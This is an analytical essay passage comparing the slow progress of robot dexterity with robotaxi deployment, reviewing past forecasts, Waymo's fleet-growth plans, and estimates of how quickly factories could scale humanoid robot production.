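Some researchers see the slow progress of robot hands as a case of Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that animals had hundreds of millions of years to evolve sight and movement, so these skills feel effortless to people despite being extremely complex. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and he thought people find it hard partly because they are not very good at it.

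Current language models can write complex software, but when they controlled a simulated humanoid, they rarely got a dish into a dishwasher rack. Anthropic found that language models handled objects far better when they supervised a pretrained robot policy than when they controlled the arm directly. Their interference made the policy perform worse on tasks it could already do, but the strongest models helped with tasks it could not do alone.

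The paradox fits other evidence less well. Moravec's examples were perception and mobility, and both have improved greatly. A robotaxi has to recognise a cyclist at dusk and move safely around them, which is close to what he thought would be hardest for computers. Engineers have also found tool use harder to reproduce than walking and running, whereas the evolutionary explanation predicts the reverse, because animals could move around long before any of them had hands.

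A simpler explanation is that developers make faster progress where they have good recordings or accurate simulations. People had already written trillions of words and driven billions of miles, and simulators model running well, but developers had no comparable recordings or simulations of touch. If this explanation is right, robots should get better at handling objects as developers collect more data, even though human hands took so long to evolve. Progress since 2023 fits that prediction, although delicate contact could still prove unusually hard to learn.

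### A head start or a harder problem?

Self-driving vehicles also took a long time to develop. In 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best one covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile course. Five vehicles finished the next race, in 2005. Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and announced in October 2010 that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with people ready to take over. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

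Robot foundation models are much newer than robotaxis. RT-2 appeared in 2023, and the success rates Google published for Gemini Robotics 2.5 show that some skills have improved quickly since then. 智东西 compares these rates with those of an earlier Google model.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
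| Taking down a hanging cup and setting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

Google chose which results to publish, and most of these rates are too low for paid work. But three years after Google started its self-driving project, no one could hail a driverless car either. Robotaxis are therefore ahead partly because work on them started earlier. It is unclear how much the earlier start explains, because the current approach to robot manipulation is new but research on manipulation goes back to the 1960s.

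The history of self-driving cars also shows that a good demo can be years away from a product. Google's cars drove impressively in 2010, but developers spent most of the following decade working on unusual situations and proof of safety. Robot developers will face a similar stage for any job in which mistakes have serious consequences.

Robotaxis, like warehouse robots, work in conditions their developers have chosen, and driving in general remains unsolved. Herger's city figures add up to about 1,600 square miles of operating area in September 2026, and Waymo added nearly 250 more in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The total is about 0.05% of US land, but it holds a far larger share of the population. Even inside these areas, Waymo suspended freeway trips for more than two months in 2026.

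### How data, compute and methods affected each machine

More data has improved both driving and manipulation, but an hour of driving data is more useful commercially because it improves the one service a robotaxi company sells, in every city. An hour of data on folding shirts helps a laundry business, but its usefulness to a robot that wires machinery depends on how well skills transfer between tasks. One developer can therefore be much closer to a useful product than another with the same number of hours of data.

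Differences in training compute explain little of why robotaxis have spread further. Waymo began its public driverless service in 2020, when developers trained the largest AI models with a tiny fraction of today's compute. Large robot developers have since had access to far more compute than Waymo could have used then. Cars have a clearer advantage in on-board computing, because a car can power and cool a faster chip than a robot can.

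Better methods have helped robotaxis and general-purpose robots in different ways. Waymo combined learned models with lidar, detailed maps and separate safety checks, which suits a company perfecting one job. Similar engineering has helped warehouse robots, but it helps much less in homes, where no one has mapped the space or decided in advance which objects the robot will meet. Robots there depend on broad pretraining that transfers to unfamiliar settings, so advances since 2023 have probably changed the prospects of general-purpose robots more than those of robotaxis.

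## How fast could deployment go from here?

Robotaxi fleets could grow several-fold by the end of 2027 if operators can get enough cars and open enough cities. General-purpose robots are harder to forecast because their deployment depends first on when they can do useful work. If a breakthrough came by the end of 2027, manufacturers could probably build a few million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, far fewer than in the highest forecasts.

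### How past robotaxi forecasts turned out

In the second half of the 2010s, executives often predicted that driverless cars would be common within about five years. Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* looked back at the Baidu, Lyft and Ford predictions in this table.

| Year | Who | Prediction | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Wang Jin, Baidu | Driverless cars on sale in China by 2020 | None went on sale |
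| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars within five years | People still drove the cars in 2021 |
| 2016 | Ford | Robotaxis without steering wheels in 2021 | No such service opened |
| 2018 | Waymo and Jaguar | Up to 20,000 Jaguars within a few years | Waymo had 1,500 in May 2025 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's service began in June 2025, with safety monitors |

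Some promises shrank before they fell due. Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, said that the car would work in only one part of a city, have a limited top speed and not be for sale, according to Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?*

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) checked 20 predictions by senior executives. None of the 18 with target dates up to 2025 had come true by the start of 2026. His standard is strict, since he doesn't count a car as fully driverless if it can request help from a remote worker.

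People have repeatedly mistaken demos for nearly finished products. In 2016, Tesla released a video of a car that seemed to drive itself. A former Tesla engineer later testified that he had helped stage it, and the car had crashed, according to *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024).

Commentators also reported plans as firm orders. Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) gave 20,000 Jaguars as an upper limit, but Route Fifty (2018), a publication for American state and local officials, reported a purchase of 20,000. It also repeated an estimate of a million rides a day in 2020, which would be 50 rides a day per car, about twice what Waymo's California cars now average.

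Cruise's early success in San Francisco did not lead to the growth it planned. It had 100 robotaxis there in September 2022 and planned to have 5,000, according to The Conversation's *We were told we'd be riding in self-driving cars by now*. General Motors suspended the service the following year after a serious crash and later closed it.

Forecasters also paid too little attention to rare events, some of which become a problem only when a fleet is large. On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation step when its service was smaller.

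The Conversation's *Why we still don't have self-driving cars on the roads in 2021* (2021) adds that the industry underestimated how safely ordinary people drive. Human drivers have fatal crashes so rarely that a self-driving car that drives well all afternoon may still be much more dangerous than the average human driver.

Sceptics have been wrong too. In 2018, Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He accepts that Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco in 2024, though with remote help. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was years away from realistically deploying a robotaxi without a steering wheel, but Tesla's Cybercab was carrying passengers in Austin by September.

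### Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars

Waymo now hopes to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, the same number it named in 2018. Dimauro reported the plan in October 2026, when the fleet had about 4,000 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) also gives a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The figures came from people familiar with the plan, not from a public announcement.

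Growing fivefold in 14.4 months means doubling about every six months:

14.4 × ln 2 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 6.2 months

The interim target requires much faster growth. Waymo would have to add about 55 cars a day to double its fleet in the last ten weeks of 2026. It would then need to add about 33 a day in 2027, which means doubling the fleet every nine months.

Whether this continues Waymo's past growth depends on the starting date. Each row of the next table is a projection that extends the growth rate between a different starting date and October 2026.

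| Growth measured from | Fleet at that date | Doubling time | Implied fleet at the end of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | about 700 | 10 months | 10,500 |
| May 2025 | about 1,500 | 12 months | 8,900 |
| November 2025 | 3,067 | 30 months | 5,600 |
| April 2026 | 3,791 | 77 months | 4,500 |

The November 2025 figure comes from a recall filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and the April 2026 figure comes from a later filing with the same agency. Both figures may include cars that were not in service. The fleet roughly doubled between May and November 2025, and extrapolating from those six months alone would give about 22,000 cars by the end of 2027.

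The forecast also depends on the size of the current fleet, which Herger puts at 4,000 to 4,500 cars. If it is 4,500 rather than 4,000, the doubling time since November 2025 falls from 30 months to 21, and the forecast rises from 5,600 cars to about 7,300.

A shortage of suitable cars probably explains the slow growth in 2026. According to Brooks, Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025 and was building 2,000 more with the manufacturer Magna. It had only about 300 of its newer, cheaper Ojai vans in service in August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). Together these come to about 3,800 vehicles, which matches the September fleet. Waymo seems to have used up its Jaguars before the Ojai arrived in large numbers, so its recent growth is a poor guide to how fast it could grow with a steady supply.

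Nearly all of the next 16,000 cars would have to be new models. That number is tiny for an industry that makes about 90 million cars a year, and Stumpf reports that Hyundai plans to make "tens of thousands" of robotaxis for Waymo. Money should not be an immediate obstacle either, because Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October. That is more than $300,000 for each additional car, though Waymo also has operating losses to cover.

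Finding passengers may be harder. At 24 rides per car per day, 20,000 cars would provide 480,000 rides a day, about five times the current estimate. More cars don't automatically bring more customers, as Waymo's empty miles in California show. Waymo would also need depots and staff to clean and charge the fleet. At February's ratio of one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars, it would need about 465 on duty at a time.

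Waymo is preparing to add about a dozen US metropolitan areas to its current 15, according to Herger. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks doubts that driverless taxis will reach 50 major US cities in 2027. He argued that Waymo would have to go from 10 cities to 50 in a year. Waymo has already passed 10, but the planned expansion would bring it to only about 27.

Waymo looks unlikely to reach the target of 8,000 cars by the end of December, because it added only about 200 to 700 in the six months to October. If its fleet keeps growing at the average rate since August 2024, it will reach about 10,000 by the end of 2027. That is a safer expectation than 20,000, though the new models could make the higher figure possible.

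### How fast could factories build robots?

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked how quickly manufacturers could increase production if robots became able to do most manual work. They assumed that demand and money would be almost unlimited, and that the factories would have ordinary human managers and workers.

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
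| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuums | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

The 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 fit this trend, because doubling every six months means quadrupling every year. If the trend lasted until 2031, manufacturers would make about 75 million humanoids that year. Denain and Rivière consider this projection very speculative, because output started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

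They looked at how wars changed production growth to estimate the effect of a sudden rise in demand. A multiplier of 2 means output doubled each year.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
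| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |
| Small attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |

Denain and Rivière treat 1.4 to 2.2 as the most relevant range. In their scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027, when humanoid output is about 200,000 a year and doubles every nine months, a yearly multiplier of 2.52. Three years of faster growth would then give between

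200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million and 200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million

humanoids a year, which they round to 10–30 million. War is an imperfect comparison. Governments could order car makers to build tanks, but useful robots might attract even more money than a war does.

A closer analysis of factories and parts gave a lower range. A new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford converted its Louisville plant in eight to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run them.

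Most robot parts would be easy to get. Brooks (2025) points out in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* that smartphones, electric scooters and household appliances have already made cameras, motors, batteries and processors cheap. The main exception is reducers, which are precise sets of gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them.

The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type used in heavily loaded joints such as the hips. At six per humanoid, that is enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. Better hands could make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators per hand, and if other companies made similar hands, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. But simple grippers may be enough for much of the work in warehouses and factories.

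Denain and Rivière conclude that if a breakthrough comes by 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, and think that more than 15 million would require unusual luck. These ranges are not a forecast that the breakthrough will happen by 2027.

The estimates are still useful for checking other claims. Brooks mentions that the chief executive of a humanoid company expects humanoids in 10% of US households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. If output grew smoothly from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to between 5 and 10 million a year at the end of 2030, factories worldwide would make only about 4.5 to 7.5 million humanoids over those three years.

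### Costs, wear and the law

A robot that works and is available may still cost too much. In the 2025 essay *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd puts the price of a humanoid at about $100,000, or $3.80 an hour over three years of continuous work. Maintenance at a third of the purchase price each year doubles this to about $7.60. But if the robot takes three times as long as a person, the work a person does in an hour costs about $23, before any supervision or computing.

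Todd expects the price to fall to about $10,000 once production has grown a thousandfold, because costs in many industries fall by about 20% each time output doubles. Ten doublings would multiply the cost by 0.8^10, or 0.11. The slow robot's work would then cost about $2.30 for each hour of human labour it replaced. But manufacturers need many customers to reach that scale, and the first customers have to pay the higher price.

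Three years of continuous work is about 26,000 hours. Brooks cites a Sawyer, a one-armed robot from his former company Rethink Robotics, which had run for 35,236 hours when an Oregon factory shut it down in 2025. Todd's assumption is therefore reasonable for a simple arm, but legs and five-fingered hands have many more parts that can wear out.

Batteries make continuous work harder for walking robots. Todd assumes that Tesla's humanoid uses 0.3 kilowatts. At that rate, a one-kilowatt-hour battery would last a little over three hours, so a robot working around the clock would need about seven charges a day. A factory could keep the work going by buying spare batteries or extra robots.

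Permits and safety rules can delay a machine that is otherwise ready. Tesla planned to offer robotaxi rides in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025. Brooks reports that it missed this target in all six cities and blames a lack of permits. By November 2026, Tesla was offering unmonitored rides in Miami, Dallas and Houston, so the delay in those cities was less than a year.

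Walking robots have a different problem with safety rules. Industrial robots must have a stop button that cuts power to the motors, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button. Rethink's robots had a circuit that braked their arms when the power went off. Brooks thinks someone still has to invent an equivalent for a robot that balances on two legs.

Liability falls more heavily on a fleet operator than on any single driver. In 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then dragged the person along the road. According to Brooks, Cruise was not fully open about what had happened. The crash led General Motors to suspend the whole Cruise service.

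Because the cars share software, one fault can also affect all of them. Waymo suspended freeway trips in May 2026 after several safety incidents. In July it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which warns that its cars could crash when driving at speed through freeway construction zones.

### Could car factories make a billion robots?

In Todd's fastest scenario, manufacturers make about a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years of robots becoming good enough. Todd assumes car factories could switch to making robots as they switched to making planes and tanks in the Second World War. The world makes 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. At 80 kilograms per robot, and with half of the capacity lost in conversion, that would be about 840 million robots a year.

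Todd's estimate is weak because it measures factory capacity by weight. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory could make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, compared with 0.1 cars for a car factory. Converting every car factory would then yield about 80 million humanoids a year based on floor space, a tenth of Todd's figure. That is still 160 times as many as the current supply of planetary reducers allows.

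One commenter on Todd's essay made a similar objection, arguing that parts suppliers and precise assembly limit production more than factory buildings do, and that the expansion would take 20 years. This is close to Todd's own slower case, in which car makers don't convert their plants and output doubles every year from 10,000, reaching a billion in about 17 years.

### What if robots build robots?

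Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if robots could do all the work of making more robots, including making the parts and building the factories. It describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers, and eventually tiny machines build things far faster than today's factories can.

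Forethought estimates that in the robot stage, the number of robots would at first double about once a year. The world's robot stock most recently took six years to double. One of Forethought's calculations starts from US manufacturing, which uses capital worth about twice the value it adds in a year. If all of that value went into new factories and machines, the capital stock would double in two years. Running the factories day and night under skilled AI control could shorten this to a year or less.

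The number of robots would double faster as they became cheaper to make. If a million capable robots doubled in number every year, reaching a billion would take ten doublings, or ten years. If the growth rate also doubled after every three doublings, as cost trends in the whole economy suggest, it would take about five and a half years.

The conclusion depends on robots replacing people at every step, because one job that still needs people can slow the whole process. If robots could assemble other robots but not repair gear-cutting machines, they would still have to wait for human technicians. Forethought calls its work a rough research note and gives no date for the start of the robot stage. Its estimate is compatible with Epoch AI's because Denain and Rivière mostly left out robots that build robots.

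### Three years, eight years or fifty?

Suppliers at the World Robot Conference in Beijing gave shorter and more specific forecasts in August 2026. Li Zhaoshi, head of the AI research institute at chip maker MetaX, told Yicai that large-scale deployment could take three to five years in semi-structured factories, where much of the work is predictable. He expected it to take five to eight years in homes and in industry generally, and said homes raise more ethical and safety problems and produce more unusual situations. Liu Wei, a vice president at chip maker Infineon, also considered three to five years possible. Yang Yuxin of Black Sesame expected five to eight years, mainly because of software.

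Li's forecast depends on robots starting work before they are fully reliable. He thinks they could do some factory jobs to a standard of eight out of ten within three years, then improve through reinforcement learning on the data they record there. Robotera's parcel robots improved this way, which supports his view. But a factory will accept an imperfect robot only if its mistakes are cheap to fix. All three men work for companies that sell chips to robot makers, so they have a reason to be optimistic.

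Brooks expects a much longer wait. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argues that people confuse the speed of research, which can seem very fast once an idea works, with the speed of deployment. He writes that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that hardware takes longer. In 1987 he saw a presentation about a self-driving car on a German freeway, and he first rode in one of Google's self-driving cars in 2012. He thinks a technology needs more than 50 years of widespread use to reshape the whole economy.

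Brooks also predicts, largely based on his argument about touch, that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Useful robots could still spread before then. He expects successful "humanoids" to have wheels and simpler grippers, with different designs for different jobs.

Brooks's forecast assumes that new technologies will keep spreading at roughly the historical pace. Waymo is partial evidence against this. Brooks describes the 38% yearly growth in SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches as very high for a complex technology, but Waymo's fleet has more than doubled each year on average since August 2024. Fast growth is easier from a small base, though, and this growth followed 15 years of development. If general-purpose robots need similarly long work on unusual situations, Brooks will be closer to the truth than the suppliers in Beijing.

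### Which trends would settle it?

These forecasts start from different events, so more than one could be right. For example, a slow decade of research could be followed by the rapid factory expansion that Todd describes. The following trends would help to distinguish between the forecasts.

| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Todd: a billion robots a year within five years | Car makers convert whole plants, and reducer output grows at least tenfold in a few years | Orders for capable robots pile up because parts are short |
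| Forethought: yearly doubling, then faster | Robots do a rising share of the work in parts factories and on building sites | Robot makers still hire people in proportion to output |
| Li: three to five years in factories | By 2031, customers reorder robots, and each technician looks after more of them | Most pilots end without a second order |
| Brooks: poor dexterity beyond 2036 | Robots still fail at delicate work after training on tens of millions of hours of video | Robots do varied handling jobs unsupervised, at close to human speed |

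Total shipments of humanoids are a weaker sign of useful deployment than where the robots go. If the share going to factories and warehouses rises well above its current 18% or so and the same customers buy again, the robots are probably worth what they cost. For robotaxis, paid rides are a better measure than fleet size, because a company with $5 billion to spend can add cars before it has passengers for them.
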